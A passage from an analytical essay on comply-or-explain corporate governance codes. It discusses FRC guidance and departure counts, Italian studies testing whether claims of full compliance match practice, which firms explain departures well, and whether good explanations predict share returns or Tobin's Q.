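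Shrives and Brennan classed 45 per cent of explanations as specific in the first period and 40 per cent in the second, about twice the share that Arcot and colleagues found. The studies used different tests, and fewer explanations pass a stricter test, so the gap does not necessarily mean that companies improved. Arcot and colleagues covered eight provisions of an older code and required verifiable facts, whereas Shrives and Brennan covered the whole code and looked for reasons that fitted the company's special circumstances. Seidl and colleagues classified the type of argument, whether or not it could be checked, and their British figure of 52 per cent is the highest of the three.

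### The FRC's five criteria

In March 2026 the FRC published its own test of a good explanation, in guidance for companies that draft them. A company should:

- set out the context, naming the provision and the circumstances;
- give a convincing rationale for what it does instead;
- consider the risks of departing and describe how it reduces them;
- say whether it intends to comply and, if so, when;
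- make the explanation understandable and persuasive.

The FRC offers the criteria as a checklist and lets each company decide how far to address each one. It cited a statement by the engineering company Rolls-Royce, explaining a departure from the provision on pay committees, as meeting all five criteria. One of its poor examples came from a company whose chair was not independent on appointment. The company wrote that this "was fully explained and justified at the time of appointment", so readers have to find an older report to learn the reason.

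The first four criteria call for facts and commitments, which a company that has them can supply without expensive lawyers. Persuasiveness is harder to defend as a test of governance, because a skilled writer can make a persuasive case for a bad arrangement. None of the five criteria calls for evidence from outside the company, although the FRC suggests mentioning shareholders' support where a company has it.

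The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) contrasts a weak and a fuller explanation for departing from Provision 21, under which larger companies should have an outsider review the board's performance at least every three years. In the weak version, a company says that it used an anonymous internal questionnaire and thought this enough. In the fuller version, a company says that an external review was due in 2021, but that its nomination committee judged each year that one would be of limited benefit because so many directors were changing. It adds that it ran internal reviews with a third-party survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and that the board will decide during 2025 what to do next.

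The second company has told its shareholders much more, though not all of it is reassuring. They now know that the board put off an outside review several years in a row and has still not promised a date. Some may think that a board with so many new members needed one more than most. They could not have raised that objection from the first explanation, so the better explanation exposes its company to harder questions.

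### Why the count rose in 2026

Each year the FRC also reads the annual reports of 100 companies that follow the code. The number disclosing at least one departure was 73 in its 2022 review, 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. In November 2026 the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) reported 39. The most common departures concerned the chair's independence, the chair's length of service and annual reviews of the board's performance.

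The count is weak evidence that companies behaved worse in the latest year. It had already fallen by 48 in three years under an unchanged code, and governance is unlikely to have improved that quickly. Much of the fall was probably due to a single provision, which called for executives' pension contributions to be brought into line with those of the wider workforce. The FRC noted in 2025 that this provision had once drawn many explanations and now drew three.

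The 2026 review was the first under the 2024 version of the code, and a new version can sharply increase the number of departures. The revision that took effect in November 2004 tightened the definition of an independent director and raised the recommended share of non-executives on the board. Arcot and colleagues found that 44 per cent of companies departed from at least one provision shortly before the revision, and Shrives and Brennan found that 75 per cent did in the first year after it. Shrives and Brennan covered the whole code rather than the eight provisions that Arcot and colleagues examined, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But the most common departures in the later study were on board independence, where the rules had just become stricter.

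The same explanation fits 2026 less well. The most demanding change in the 2024 code, Provision 29's stronger duty on boards to account for internal controls, applies only to financial years that begin in 2026 or later, so companies had not yet had to report on it. The three most common departures in 2026 concern matters that the previous code also covered, and all three were already among the most frequent in 2025. The new wording may have prompted some boards to review their arrangements, but new demands probably account for only part of the rise.

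The FRC draws its sample of 100 companies at random, from all sizes, so the count would vary from year to year even if nothing changed. Two random samples of 100 from an unchanged population would differ by 14 or more about one time in 25, so chance alone is an unlikely but plausible explanation.

A shift towards smaller companies in the sample would also raise the count. The 2026 review was the first to assess small companies separately, and the FRC found that they departed slightly more often than the rest, but its announcement did not give the number of small companies. Size alone is unlikely to explain the rise of 14 departures. If small companies departed ten percentage points more often than others, which is a generous reading of "slightly", replacing a sample with no small companies by one made up entirely of them would add only ten departures. The 2025 sample already included small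 companies, so the effect would be smaller still.

Companies may also have become more willing to admit departures. The FRC has urged them for years to use the code's flexibility, and according to The Accountant's *Strides made in corporate governance reporting but more work needed*, it saw more companies openly reporting departures where they might once have stated compliance. The FRC has also caught companies wrongly claiming full compliance, so the 25 per cent rate in 2025 may have been somewhat too low. When a company starts reporting a departure it used to omit, the count rises even though the company has become more honest.

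The FRC could narrow these possibilities by checking the next annual reports of the same 100 companies it sampled in 2025. Readers could then see whether boards had changed or had only described themselves differently. A count of how many of the 39 gave a specific reason would be even more useful. The FRC praised some explanations that set out the risks and the mitigating action, but called the overall quality inconsistent, much as it had in earlier years. FM magazine's *UK FRC* quotes the FRC's 2023 review on companies that gave a timetable for complying but no reason for departing from the code.

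## Can a firm's claim of full compliance be trusted?

A company that claims full compliance gives no explanations for readers to judge, so the only way to test the claim is to compare it with the company's actual governance arrangements. Researchers have done this for listed companies in Italy, and the FRC has done it less systematically in Britain.

### Dealings with related parties in Italy

A related party transaction is a deal between a company and someone with power over it, such as a director or a controlling shareholder. Suppose a family owns 51 per cent of a company and sells it a warehouse for €10 million more than the building is worth. The family gains €10 million and loses €5.1 million through its shares, so it ends up €4.9 million ahead at the other shareholders' expense.

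Bianchi, Ciavarella and colleagues (2010), in *Comply or explain*, used these deals to test what compliance with the Italian code meant in practice. They worked at Consob, the Italian market regulator, which was drafting its own rules on the subject. They started with all 262 companies on the main Italian market at the end of 2007 and dropped 26 whose documents they could not find. Families controlled 174 of the remaining 236.

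The code recommended that each board adopt a procedure for approving such deals and decide which ones needed an opinion from the audit committee or outside experts. A commentary added examples of good practice, which companies only had to consider. Bianchi and colleagues scored each company's procedure from 0 to 5 on an indicator they called CoRe.

| What they scored | Full marks | Partial marks |
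|---|---|---|
| How the company picks out significant deals | 2 for a numerical threshold that also covers routine business | 1 if routine business is exempt; 0.5 if it is covered but there is no objective threshold |
| Audit committee's opinion before approval | 1 if binding | 0.5 if not binding |
| Outside experts | 1 if independent directors choose them | 0.5 if the board chooses them |
| Directors with an interest in the deal | 1 if they must abstain or leave | 0.75 if the vote must be unanimous; 0.5 if abstaining is optional |

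The average score was 1.76. Bianchi and colleagues counted a company as actually compliant if it scored above 2, and 77 of the 236 (33 per cent) did. Assonime, the association of Italian listed companies, had found that 250 of 291 companies (86 per cent) described a procedure in line with the code.

The 86 per cent therefore refers to one procedure, not the whole code. The abstract of the article's published version, *Comply or Explain*, blurs this by describing the figure as the share of companies that claim formal compliance with the code's provisions.

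### What a claim was worth

The 33 per cent is a share of all the companies that Bianchi and colleagues scored, whether or not they claimed to comply. An investor reading a claim needs to know what share of the companies making it had good procedures. The study does not report that share, but it can be at most about 38 per cent. Of every 100 companies, 86 claimed to comply and 33 had good procedures, so even if all 33 were among the 86, they would make up only 38 per cent of them.

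The two groups of companies were not identical, but this changes the limit very little. If all 236 scored companies were among Assonime's 291, the scoring left out at most 55 claimants. At least 195 of the scored companies therefore made the claim, and 77 is 39.5 per cent of 195.

An investor who had not read a company's report would have put the chance of a good procedure at 33 per cent. Reading a claim of compliance could raise that to 38 or 39 per cent at most. Because 86 per cent of companies make the same claim, it can raise the probability of anything by no more than about a sixth of its original value, however strictly someone defines good practice.

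The gap between claims and practice depends on how compliance is defined. A company might review routine deals but set no objective threshold, ask for a non-binding committee opinion, let the board choose the experts and leave abstention optional. It would score exactly 2 and fail, even though it has something in place under every heading and could fairly say that it followed the code. A low CoRe score does not prove that a claim was false, because much of the score depends on practices that the code only suggested.

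A more lenient pass mark narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Of the 234 companies Bianchi and colleagues scored, 150, or 64 per cent, scored above 1. The 51 companies that scored 0.5 or less had the weakest grounds for claiming compliance, because none had a numerical threshold and each had at most one safeguard, in its weaker form. Only 41 companies in Assonime's survey made no claim, so if the groups overlap as described above, at least ten of the 51 claimed to comply.

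High compliance rates elsewhere in Europe may also reflect how closely monitors checked. Bianchi and colleagues cite national monitors that mostly ticked boxes and found rates of 95 per cent in the Netherlands, 84 per cent in Germany and nearly 80 per cent in Belgium. The Portuguese and Spanish market regulators examined companies in more depth and reported rates of 58 per cent and nearly 75 per cent respectively. The codes differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

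### Which companies did more than claim

Of the features Bianchi and colleagues examined, an audit committee with a majority of independent directors had the clearest link to higher scores, a difference of about 0.7 points. Some of that link may be built into the indicator, because a company earns marks for consulting its audit committee. The number of independent directors on the whole board made no significant difference.

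Companies scored about 0.6 points higher when foreign institutional investors attended their shareholder meetings. Having such investors as large shareholders had no significant effect. Good procedures might attract engaged investors rather than result from them, so Bianchi and colleagues repeated the analysis using attendance in 2005, before the code was revised in 2006. The link with foreign investors fell to about 0.4 points but remained. This makes it less likely that investors were responding to the new procedures, though a company that was already well run could have attracted them in 2005 and written good procedures later.

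Each director appointed by minority shareholders was associated with a score 0.10 to 0.16 points higher, but only 26 companies had such a director, and the result was not significant in every model. Companies controlled through pyramids tended to have lower scores. In a pyramid, a family might own 51 per cent of a holding company that owns 51 per cent of the listed company. The family controls the listed company but bears only 26 per cent of its losses, so the overpriced warehouse earns it €7.4 million instead of €4.9 million. The statistical evidence on pyramids is fairly weak, but it fits this incentive.

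Companies in the index of the largest Italian shares claimed to comply more often than those outside the main indices (95 per cent against 75) and passed the CoRe test more often (44 per cent against 24). So at most 47 in 100 claims from the largest companies were right, against 32 in 100 for the others. Once Bianchi and colleagues allowed for boards and ownership, size no longer mattered significantly, and neither did family control. All the features together explained less than a fifth of the variation in scores, so an investor could not have relied on them instead of reading the procedure.

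### Governance champions

Venanzi, in *Real compliance with the Corporate Governance Code or box-ticking*, tested whether a good ranking is a safer guide than a company's own claim, using 23 Italian listed financial companies, mostly banks. Thirteen of them were "champions", with top places in a governance index compiled by the consultancy The European House – Ambrosetti. The index gives credit for things that are easy to count, such as the numbers of independent directors and board meetings. Venanzi read the companies' 2022 governance reports for two things that are harder to count: whether directors who were called independent really were, and whether board members received their papers in time.

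Champions also concealed departures. One did not disclose that two of its directors had passed the code's nine-year limit for independence. Another did not hold the separate meeting of independent directors that the code recommended, and wrote instead about how many independent directors it had. Some companies did not say whether board papers had arrived on time. Two others admitted that some papers were late but played this down, although the papers concerned decisions as important as the strategic plan.

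The champions did better at explaining how they had responded to the committee behind the Italian code, which writes to companies each year about common weaknesses. About 40 per cent of them explained in detail what they had done, against 20 per cent of the rest. The index may therefore measure a real difference between companies, but a high place in it did not rule out undisclosed departures.

Venanzi calls the study a pilot and says its findings are not statistically significant. It covers two areas of the code, which she chose partly because companies often fail to comply with them, and it relies on her own reading of the reports. It shows that well-ranked companies can hide departures, but not how common this is.

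### What the FRC found in Britain

In February 2021 the FRC described the undisclosed departures it had found in a random sample of 100 companies, some of them at companies that claimed full compliance. It did not say how many companies were involved, so Britain has no equivalent of the Italian figures. Hawes, Sykes and Ward, of the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, described the finding slightly differently, saying that an unexpectedly high number of companies claimed full compliance but could not demonstrate it in their reports.

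A company may do what a provision recommends but fail to show it. Provisions 23, 26 and 41 ask companies to describe the work of three board committees, and Provision 41 alone has seven elements. Some companies left elements out of their descriptions and still claimed compliance. Other cases involved conduct rather than disclosure. Some companies had no policy on how long executives should keep their shares after leaving. They wrote that they would consider one later, but did not report this as non-compliance. One company's chair had been on the board for more than 20 years, and the company did not acknowledge departing from the nine-year limit.

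Auditors would probably not have caught most of this. The FRC singled out Provisions 5, 19, 23, 26, 36, 38, 40 and 41 for a lack of transparency. Of these, the auditors' review under the current listing rule covers only Provision 26. In Italy, Bianchi and colleagues found no independent monitoring of individual companies' statements.

### Mistake or concealment?

Some false claims of full compliance result from unclear wording in the codes. The FRC wrote in 2021 that companies should report even a limited extension of the chair's tenure beyond nine years as a departure, but the wording of Provision 19 does not make this clear. The Italian code says that a director with ties to a "significant" shareholder is not independent, but it does not say what percentage makes a shareholder significant. One group in Venanzi's sample treated two shareholders with more than 5 per cent of the votes each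 as not significant. Venanzi doubts that judgement, but the code does not clearly forbid it.

Other cases look like carelessness. Two banks gave directors' dates of birth instead of the dates of their first appointment. Another company justified having no lead independent director by citing the looser rules of an earlier code, although it had declared that it followed the new one. That may have been an oversight, or the company may have cited the old rules because they suited it.

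No reading of Provision 19 can excuse a chair's 20 years on the board. A company that writes a paragraph drawing attention away from its failure to hold a meeting has probably not overlooked that failure either. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Box-tickers beware*, the FRC also found that non-compliant companies too often gave vague explanations instead of declaring a departure, and did so year after year. Repetition does not prove intent, since companies often reuse last year's text, but that excuse weakens each time the FRC publishes the same criticism.

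If the mistakes were random, some companies would report departures they had not made. None of these studies describes such a case, but the researchers were looking for false claims of compliance. The errors could also favour companies without any plan to deceive, because a company secretary is more likely to recheck an embarrassing answer than a comfortable one. Bianchi and colleagues similarly suggest that if a formal statement of compliance satisfies investors, companies will provide one and feel little need to do more.

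Venanzi considers both self-interest and good faith as possible motives. Directors who are independent only in name approve executives' proposals more readily. But a bank may believe that a director with ten years' experience understands its risks better than a newcomer, and studies of bank boards do not consistently find that more independent directors improve results. That belief would justify departing from the nine-year limit, but it does not explain hiding the departure, since the code allows a bank to give this reason.

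Whether a false claim of full compliance was deliberate matters for legal liability and for how far to trust the rest of the company's report. It matters less to an investor who only wants to know whether the chair has served longer than the code recommends, because the claim is wrong either way.

### Reading an open departure

Suppose 100 companies are subject to a nine-year limit on how long a chair can serve. Eighty keep to it, ten exceed it and say so, and ten exceed it but claim full compliance. Investors who rank the companies by declared departures put the ten concealers level with the 80 that comply and the ten candid companies at the bottom, even though the candid companies have the same kind of board as the concealers and report more honestly.

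The ranking is still useful for judging the chair's tenure. Only ten of the 90 claims are false, so on that measure a company that claims compliance is the safer choice. But investors are wrong to treat the ranking as a measure of the company's governance in general. Investors in Italy had even less reason to prefer companies that claimed compliance, because the claim added so little to what they could have guessed.

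An admitted departure is easier to believe than a claim of compliance, because a company has little to gain from inventing one. But admitting a departure exposes a company to criticism of its explanation, which it would avoid by hiding the departure. In its 2021 report, the FRC counted 74 departures and judged only four of the explanations to be of high quality. Yet the FRC (2025) calls clear explanations "just as valid as compliance".

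A company that discloses one departure may still omit others. Only some of the companies that the FRC caught omitting departures had claimed full compliance, so the rest may have disclosed one departure and left out another. Some companies are also better placed to be open. The two largest banks in Venanzi's sample openly refused to set numerical thresholds for judging directors' business ties, arguing that fixed figures would lead to automatic decisions. Venanzi attributes their openness partly to their bargaining power.

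An admission reveals most about a company when outsiders could not have found the departure themselves. Tarnside reveals little by admitting that Helen Marsh has served more than nine years, because her biography already shows it. If the company admitted that directors had received the papers for a major acquisition the night before the vote, it would be telling shareholders something they could hardly have discovered.

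## Which firms explain their departures well?

Some kinds of company explain their departures better than others. Most of the evidence on whether this reflects care, regulatory sophistication or circumstance comes from studies that grade explanations and look for company traits associated with high grades.

### Size matters, up to a point

The Australian Stock Exchange asks companies that depart from its recommendations "if not, why not?". Lama and Anderson (2019), in *"If not, why not" form of governance*, studied how 258 listed companies responded to two of its board recommendations between 2004 and 2007. They classified the responses as full compliance, an adequate explanation, an inadequate explanation or no explanation. They estimated how six traits shifted the odds between these outcomes: size, ownership concentration, profitability, liquidity, age, and the ratio of market value to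 book value.

Only company size had an important effect, and larger companies gave better explanations. Small companies used their freedom to depart but tended not to meet the reporting duty that goes with it.

The constraints of being small may explain why a company departs from the code, and the FRC found in 2026 that small British companies depart slightly more often than others. But those constraints do not explain why a small company leaves out the reason, which is often the easiest to state, because anyone can check that a board of four cannot fill three committees. The company may have nobody who knows what the exchange expects, or it may think that nobody will read the explanation.

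Galle (2014), in *‘Comply or explain’ in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK*, examined 237 annual accounts for 2005 to 2007. Company size predicted both how far companies complied and how well they explained their departures, as did the number of years a country had applied comply-or-explain. Galle still judged the explanations insufficient overall. The finding on years is weaker than the finding on size because it rests on only five countries, and those with a long-established code may differ in other ways, such as how actively their shareholders vote.

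Among very large companies, size seems to matter less. Arcot and Bruno (2012), in *Do Standard Corporate Governance Practices Matter in Family Firms?*, used much the same FTSE 350 reports as their earlier study with Faure-Grimaud. They estimated that doubling a company's market value cut the odds of an unexplained departure, relative to full compliance, by about 17 per cent, but a difference that size could easily be chance. Every company in the FTSE 350 can probably afford a competent company secretary and has some analysts following it. If explaining well takes a fixed amount of expertise, extra size should stop helping once a company has that expertise.

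### Analysts and owners in the Netherlands

Dutch companies are useful for studying outside scrutiny because the country's financial regulator checked only that a governance statement was present, so any pressure to explain departures well had to come from elsewhere. One researcher read the statements of Dutch listed companies for 2005 to 2009 and recorded whether each departure had no explanation, a generic one or one specific to the firm. The average company departed from nearly six provisions a year. It gave specific explanations for about 2.2 of them, generic ones for 2.7 and none for 0.8, and this mix hardly changed over the five years.

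Explanations were more informative at companies with more analyst coverage or more concentrated ownership, and less informative at companies that relied more on debt. Strong boards also seemed to go with better explanations, though the evidence was only indicative. The presence of institutional investors made no apparent difference, which is surprising because comply-or-explain relies on them to judge the explanations.

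The link with analysts suggests that companies explain themselves better when someone is likely to ask questions, but analysts also prefer to follow large companies. When the researcher replaced the number of analysts with membership of the main Amsterdam index, the results were similar, and that version of the model explained the most variation. Index members are the largest companies on the exchange, so the number of analysts may partly measure size.

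No version of the model accounted for more than about 17 per cent of the variation in the quality of explanations, so companies with similar size, ownership and debt still wrote very different ones. Some of that difference may reflect how carefully their boards had thought, and the rest could come from a talented company secretary or inconsistent grading. Readers cannot predict the quality of a company's explanation from its traits alone, so they have some reason to read it.

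The finding on ownership is hard to reconcile with the others, since ownership made no important difference in Australia. The Dutch measure squared each stake of 5 per cent or more and summed the squares, so one holder with 40 per cent scores 0.16, while four holders with 10 per cent each score 0.04 together. It included institutions as well as families, and a large institution may want written reasons where a founding family would get them in conversation.

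### When companies give the same reasons

*Uniformity as response to soft law* (2011) covers 126 Dutch listed companies. The companies followed most of the code, possibly because they feared for their reputations, and tended to adopt the same recommendations. When they departed from it, they gave similar arguments. The researchers concluded that this uniformity is at odds with a code meant to let companies differ, and that stricter rules may be necessary.

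Companies can give similar explanations without copying each other. Dutch companies departed especially often from recommendations on executives' pay, and many of them may have faced the same obstacle, such as contracts signed before the code existed. If so, they could all truthfully give the same reason, as the circumstance reading predicts.

If companies copy each other's explanations, however, the explanations become a weaker signal. Suppose that 100 companies depart from a provision and that 40 of them are careful. At first, 30 of the careful companies describe what they do instead, and six careless ones invent a similar explanation. A company that gives this explanation therefore has a 30 in 36, or 83 per cent, chance of being careful. Of the 64 companies that do not give it, only ten, or 16 per cent, are careful.

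If 24 more careless companies notice that the argument works and copy it, only half of the companies using it will be careful, which is not much more than the 40 per cent the reader would have assumed before reading any explanations. The companies that don't use it will look better than before, because ten of the remaining 40 are careful. Copying therefore helps the careless companies that don't use the argument as well as those that copied it.

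Firms can copy arguments much more easily than facts, so readers can guard against copied explanations by giving weight only to the parts that would be false at another company.

### Family companies in Britain

Arcot and Bruno tested the role of circumstance more directly. They classified a company as a family company if an individual, a family or a private firm owned by one of them held at least 10 per cent of the votes, and as widely held otherwise. For each of eight provisions, they gave a company two points if it complied or gave a specific reason for departing, one if its explanation was vague and none if it departed without explanation. Three graduate students graded the explanations independently.

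| Share of annual reports | Family companies | Widely held companies |
|---|---|---|
| Followed all eight provisions | 24% | 34% |
| Left at least one departure unexplained | 22% | 14% |
| Explained every departure, at least one of them vaguely | 46% | 44% |
| Explained every departure specifically | 8% | 8% |

The family companies departed more, but it is less clear that they gave worse explanations. Among reports with at least one departure, about 29 per cent of those from family companies left one unexplained, against 21 per cent of the others. This may be partly because a company with more departures has more chances to leave one unexplained. When Arcot and Bruno used the size of the family's stake instead of a yes-or-no measure of family control, larger stakes still went with more departures, but no longer with any difference in the quality of explanations.

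The family companies departed mainly from provisions about who watches the managers. Their odds of following all four provisions on the board's make-up and leadership were about a third of those for comparable widely held companies. The two groups did not differ significantly on pay committees and notice periods. The family may have less need for independent directors because it watches the managers itself, or it may want fewer of them because they would constrain it.

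Arcot and Bruno used performance to choose between these explanations. They reasoned that if families were avoiding oversight to take money out of their companies, those companies should do worse. But returns on assets, measured against the median for each industry, were 4.4 per cent at family companies and 4.5 per cent at the others. After allowing for size, debt and other traits, family companies that departed from the code also did no worse than widely held companies that complied. They concluded that a large shareholder's oversight can substitute for a board's.

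Return on assets is not a very sensitive measure for this purpose. The average family company in the sample had assets of about £1.4 billion, so overpaying the family by £10 million for a warehouse would overstate its assets by less than 1 per cent and barely change its return. Share prices should reflect such dealings better, if investors suspect them. Arcot and Bruno therefore repeated the analysis with the ratio of market value to book value, and the results were similar. However, only 192 of the annual reports came from family companies, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

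Arcot and Bruno also note that British law protects minority shareholders well, and they doubt that voluntary codes work as safely in countries where the law is weaker. Families in Britain may treat minority shareholders fairly because the courts and regulators leave them little choice. Many of the Italian procedures for dealings with related parties were weak. Those procedures guard against a danger that a family's own oversight cannot remove.

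Unexplained departures seem to mean different things in widely held and family companies. Widely held companies that left a departure unexplained earned about two percentage points less on their assets the next year than other widely held companies, though the evidence is statistically weak. Arcot and Bruno found no such gap among family companies. They also found that fewer analysts followed family companies, which may leave out their reasons partly because they have fewer readers to satisfy.

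### Companies that need the rule most

Outsiders can't easily tell a company that departs because it has other controls from one that departs because its managers want none. Barzuza (2018), in *Inefficient Tailoring*, argues that managers who want no controls are common when American companies choose their own governance. A company most needs a constraint when the market is too weak to discipline its managers, and such a market is also too weak to make them adopt the constraint. This is a problem for defenders of choice, who assume that the market will punish a company that refuses a constraint it needs.

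Flotation ought to be the exception, because the owners then bear the cost of bad governance in the price they get for their shares. Barzuza shows how the exception can fail. In her example, a constraint is worth 14 to company A's shareholders and 2 to company B's, while avoiding it is worth 11 to A's managers and 1 to B's. If only companies like A refused the constraint, investors would pay 14 less for any company that did so. That is more than the 11 A's managers would gain, so A would accept the constraint.

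She then supposes that a third of the companies without the constraint are like B and lack it for no particular reason, perhaps because a local lawyer used a standard form. Investors now expect the constraint to be worth two-thirds of 14 plus one-third of 2, which is 10, and take only that much off the price. A's managers would rather lose 10 than give up 11, so A refuses the constraint, while B accepts it. With these numbers, A refuses whenever more than a quarter of the companies without the constraint are like B. Standard wording therefore confuses readers and also makes it cheaper for a badly governed company to depart.

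The rules on independent directors provide some of her best evidence. Many American companies had appointed a majority of independent directors before 2002, and researchers did not find that those companies performed better. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required independent audit committees, the main exchanges made independent majorities compulsory. Share prices rose at the companies that had to change, except the small ones. Later studies found that boards forced to add independent directors became quicker to replace a chief executive after poor results. The companies that gained most had not chosen independent directors voluntarily.

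Foreign companies show a similar pattern when they list their shares in the United States and accept its stricter rules. Investors reward a US listing most when a controlling shareholder has far more votes than money at stake, as in the Italian pyramids. Yet a one per cent increase in the gap between votes and money at stake was associated with a fall of about two per cent in the probability of listing.

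How often companies have to correct their accounts is a more direct measure of conduct. Nevada's company law shields directors and officers from most claims for disloyalty unless they acted with intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. Barzuza and David Smith found that 12.5 per cent of companies incorporated there corrected their accounts in a given year between 2000 and 2011, compared with 7.4 per cent in Delaware. After allowing for industry and other traits, Nevada companies were 20 to 30 per cent more likely to correct their accounts. The evidence on whether investors valued them less was inconclusive.

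Barzuza accepts that none of this is direct proof and that each result could have another explanation. Most of the studies she cites were designed to answer other questions. Some evidence also favours the opposite view, since small companies adopt fewer constraints and compliance costs them proportionally more. She adds that this may not be efficient either, because few analysts follow small companies and their share prices may not reflect how well they are governed.

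Her argument conflicts less with Arcot and Bruno's than it seems to. In both, departing from a provision is harmless when something else controls the risk it addresses. Family control does so when the risk comes from managers, but at the foreign companies that avoid American listings, the risk comes from the controlling shareholder. Outsiders should therefore ask which risk a provision addresses and who at the company has both the power and the motive to control that risk. For example, a family company without a senior independent director is less worrying than one without a procedure for its dealings with the family.

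### Lawyers, readers or care

Across wide samples, larger companies explain their departures better, which is a reason not to treat a poor explanation from a small company as proof of carelessness. Ownership is a more reliable predictor of whether a company departs than of how well it explains. These results don't show why size helps. A large company has more lawyers, more people reading its report and perhaps a better board, and a study that measures only size can't separate their effects. The Australian study had no measure of analysts or legal staff. The Dutch study did count analysts, but could not show that they caused the better explanations.

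The FRC could isolate the effect of expertise by offering free drafting help to a randomly chosen half of the small companies that follow the code, then comparing their next reports with those of the other half. As with an official template, the help would have to prompt companies for facts and not supply sentences. If the companies that received it explained their departures better than the rest, that would show a lack of expertise had been holding them back.

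To test whether outside scrutiny improves explanations, a researcher needs the number of readers to change for reasons unrelated to the company. This can happen when two stockbrokers merge and drop one of the two analysts who covered the same company. A researcher could also compare companies just inside and just outside the FTSE 100, which are about the same size, though those inside probably attract more attention. The border of the FTSE 350 would work less well, because the code sets stricter standards for companies above it. Worse explanations after a merger of brokers, or better ones just inside the FTSE 100, would indicate that companies explain themselves better when more people are reading.

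Care is the hardest of the three to isolate, but the American rules on independent directors suggest a method. If Parliament made the nine-year limit on chairs compulsory, a researcher who had already graded the explanations of every company over the limit could compare how their share prices responded. If the specific explanations were honest, those companies would lose chairs worth keeping, and their share prices should fall or stay level on the news. Companies that had printed boilerplate should gain, as the American companies did when they had to appoint independent directors. If both groups gained equally, the specific explanations had not helped investors identify which companies had good reason to depart.

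The comparison would have to be between companies of similar size that are followed by similar numbers of analysts. It would also need a provision from which many companies depart, unlike the British provisions on non-executive directors.

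## Do firms that explain well perform better?

Researchers can test explanations without waiting for Parliament to change a rule, by checking whether companies that explain their departures well go on to do better than companies that don't. Most such studies have measured how shareholders fared, using share returns, market value or accounting profit. Their results conflict, and even a clear result would be little evidence of how a company treats people who don't own its shares.

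### Share returns in Britain

Arcot and colleagues sorted their FTSE 350 companies into two portfolios each year. The first held companies that followed all eight provisions or gave specific explanations for not doing so. The second held companies that did not follow all eight and gave a general reason or none. The first portfolio returned on average 5 per cent a year more than the second.

Two of the researchers then compared companies with similar market values and similar book-to-market ratios. A company's book-to-market ratio is the value of shareholders' equity in its accounts divided by its stock market value. Both traits tend to affect returns, whatever a company's governance. After this adjustment, the gap grew to more than 12 per cent a year.

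Among companies that departed from the code, those that gave specific explanations had higher returns than those that gave none, and about the same returns as companies that complied. Companies that complied did not significantly outperform all departing companies taken together. If these results hold, investors at the time could have learned more from a company's reasons for departing than from its number of departures.

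A gap of 12 per cent a year seems too large to come from a few sentences in an annual report. Arcot and colleagues did not allow for momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising for some months, though they thought it probably differed between the groups. If companies whose shares were already doing well were also more likely to improve their governance, their shares would have stayed ahead for a while even if nobody read the reports. Few companies gave specific explanations, so a handful could have moved that group's average. The data also leave out the returns of companies that collapsed before the end of 2003.

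The supermarket chain Morrison shows how much the period studied matters. It departed from six of the eight provisions, had no non-executive directors, and explained this poorly or not at all. Its share price kept pace with the market until July 2004, so a comparison of returns up to June would have shown no underperformance. In July it issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, after taking over its rival Safeway, and within a year its shares had fallen nearly 40 per cent behind the FTSE 100. The case does not prove that independent directors would have prevented the trouble, since takeovers also go wrong at companies with good boards.

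In the long run, good governance should not produce higher returns. Once investors know that a company is well run, they pay more for its shares, and anyone who buys at the higher price earns an ordinary return. Investors may even accept a lower return if they think the company is safer. Ali (2024), *Real Effects of the German Corporate Governance Code*, reviewed 24 studies of the consequences of comply-or-explain and similar rules. In one of them, Kaspereit, Lopatta and Zimmermann estimated that each additional recommendation a German company followed lowered the return its shareholders required by about 0.17 percentage points. Companies that explain well can therefore earn higher returns than others only while investors are still learning to tell them apart, and Arcot and colleagues concluded that the market had not fully priced in the difference.

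### Market value and profit

Later researchers mostly looked at the level of share prices, using Tobin's Q, which is a company's market value divided by the value of its assets in the accounts. Suppose Tarnside has assets of £100 million, and lenders, suppliers and others have claims on £60 million of that. If its shares together trade for £90 million, adding the £60 million gives a market value of £150 million for the whole company, and a Q of 1.5.

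Good management could explain why Tarnside is worth more than its recorded assets, but so could patents or fast-growing sales, because accounts leave out much of what a company develops itself. Among the German companies Ali studied, the smaller ones had an average Q of 2.3 and spent 14 per cent of sales on research and development, compared with 1.6 and 3 per cent for the larger ones.

*Governance Quality in a “Comply or Explain” Governance Disclosure Regime* (Luo and Salterio, 2014) scored Canadian companies on 47 recommended practices, giving no points for an unexplained departure, one for following the practice, and two for explaining an alternative that served the same purpose. *Firm Performance and Comply or Explain Disclosure in Corporate Governance* (Rose, 2016) scored Danish companies on 71 recommendations. A company earned a point for following a recommendation or reasonably explaining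 why it hadn't, and nothing for a poor explanation or a claim of compliance that its own documents contradicted.

Ullah, Ahmad and colleagues, in *Governance disclosure quality and market valuation of firms in UK and Germany*, scored each explanation from 1 (no explanation) to 5 (specific to the company). A company's overall score was the average, or 5 if it followed the whole code. Ali used almost the same index. Ronoowah and Seetanah (2024), in *Governance disclosure quality and firm performance*, built an index of how informative explanations were in Mauritius. Profit in these studies means return on equity (profit as a share of the shareholders' stake) or return on assets.

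| Sample | Years | Link with Tobin's Q | Link with profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 650 Canadian companies | 2006 | Strong and positive | Weak and positive |
| 155 Danish companies | 2010 | None | Positive |
| 60 British companies | 2007–2011 | Positive | Not tested |
| 60 German companies | 2007–2011 | Not significant | Not tested |
| 106 German companies | 2015–2018 | Not significant | Negative |
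| 38 Mauritian companies | 2009–2019 | Not significant | Not significant |

Ullah and colleagues report a positive link in both Britain and Germany in their introduction, but their estimates support it only for Britain. A British company that scored one point higher on the five-point scale had a Q 0.015 higher, about 3 per cent of the average. The German estimate was larger, at 0.039, but so imprecise that the true figure could easily be zero. Their data therefore do not show that explanations matter more in Britain.

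The Q figures behind these estimates look wrong. Ullah and colleagues report an average Q of 0.51 in Britain and 0.61 in Germany, while Ali, using the same stated formula, reports 1.90 for Germany. Ullah and colleagues attribute their low values to subtracting deferred taxes, but Ali subtracted them too. Tarnside's Q would still be 0.6 if its shares were worthless, so 0.51 is hard to believe as an average for sixty large British companies. The article also gives companies' assets in millions of euros, but the figures make sense only in thousands. If the researchers divided share values in millions by assets in thousands, share values would barely affect Q, which would mostly measure the share of each company financed by creditors. This is only a guess, but the British result deserves little weight until someone recalculates it.

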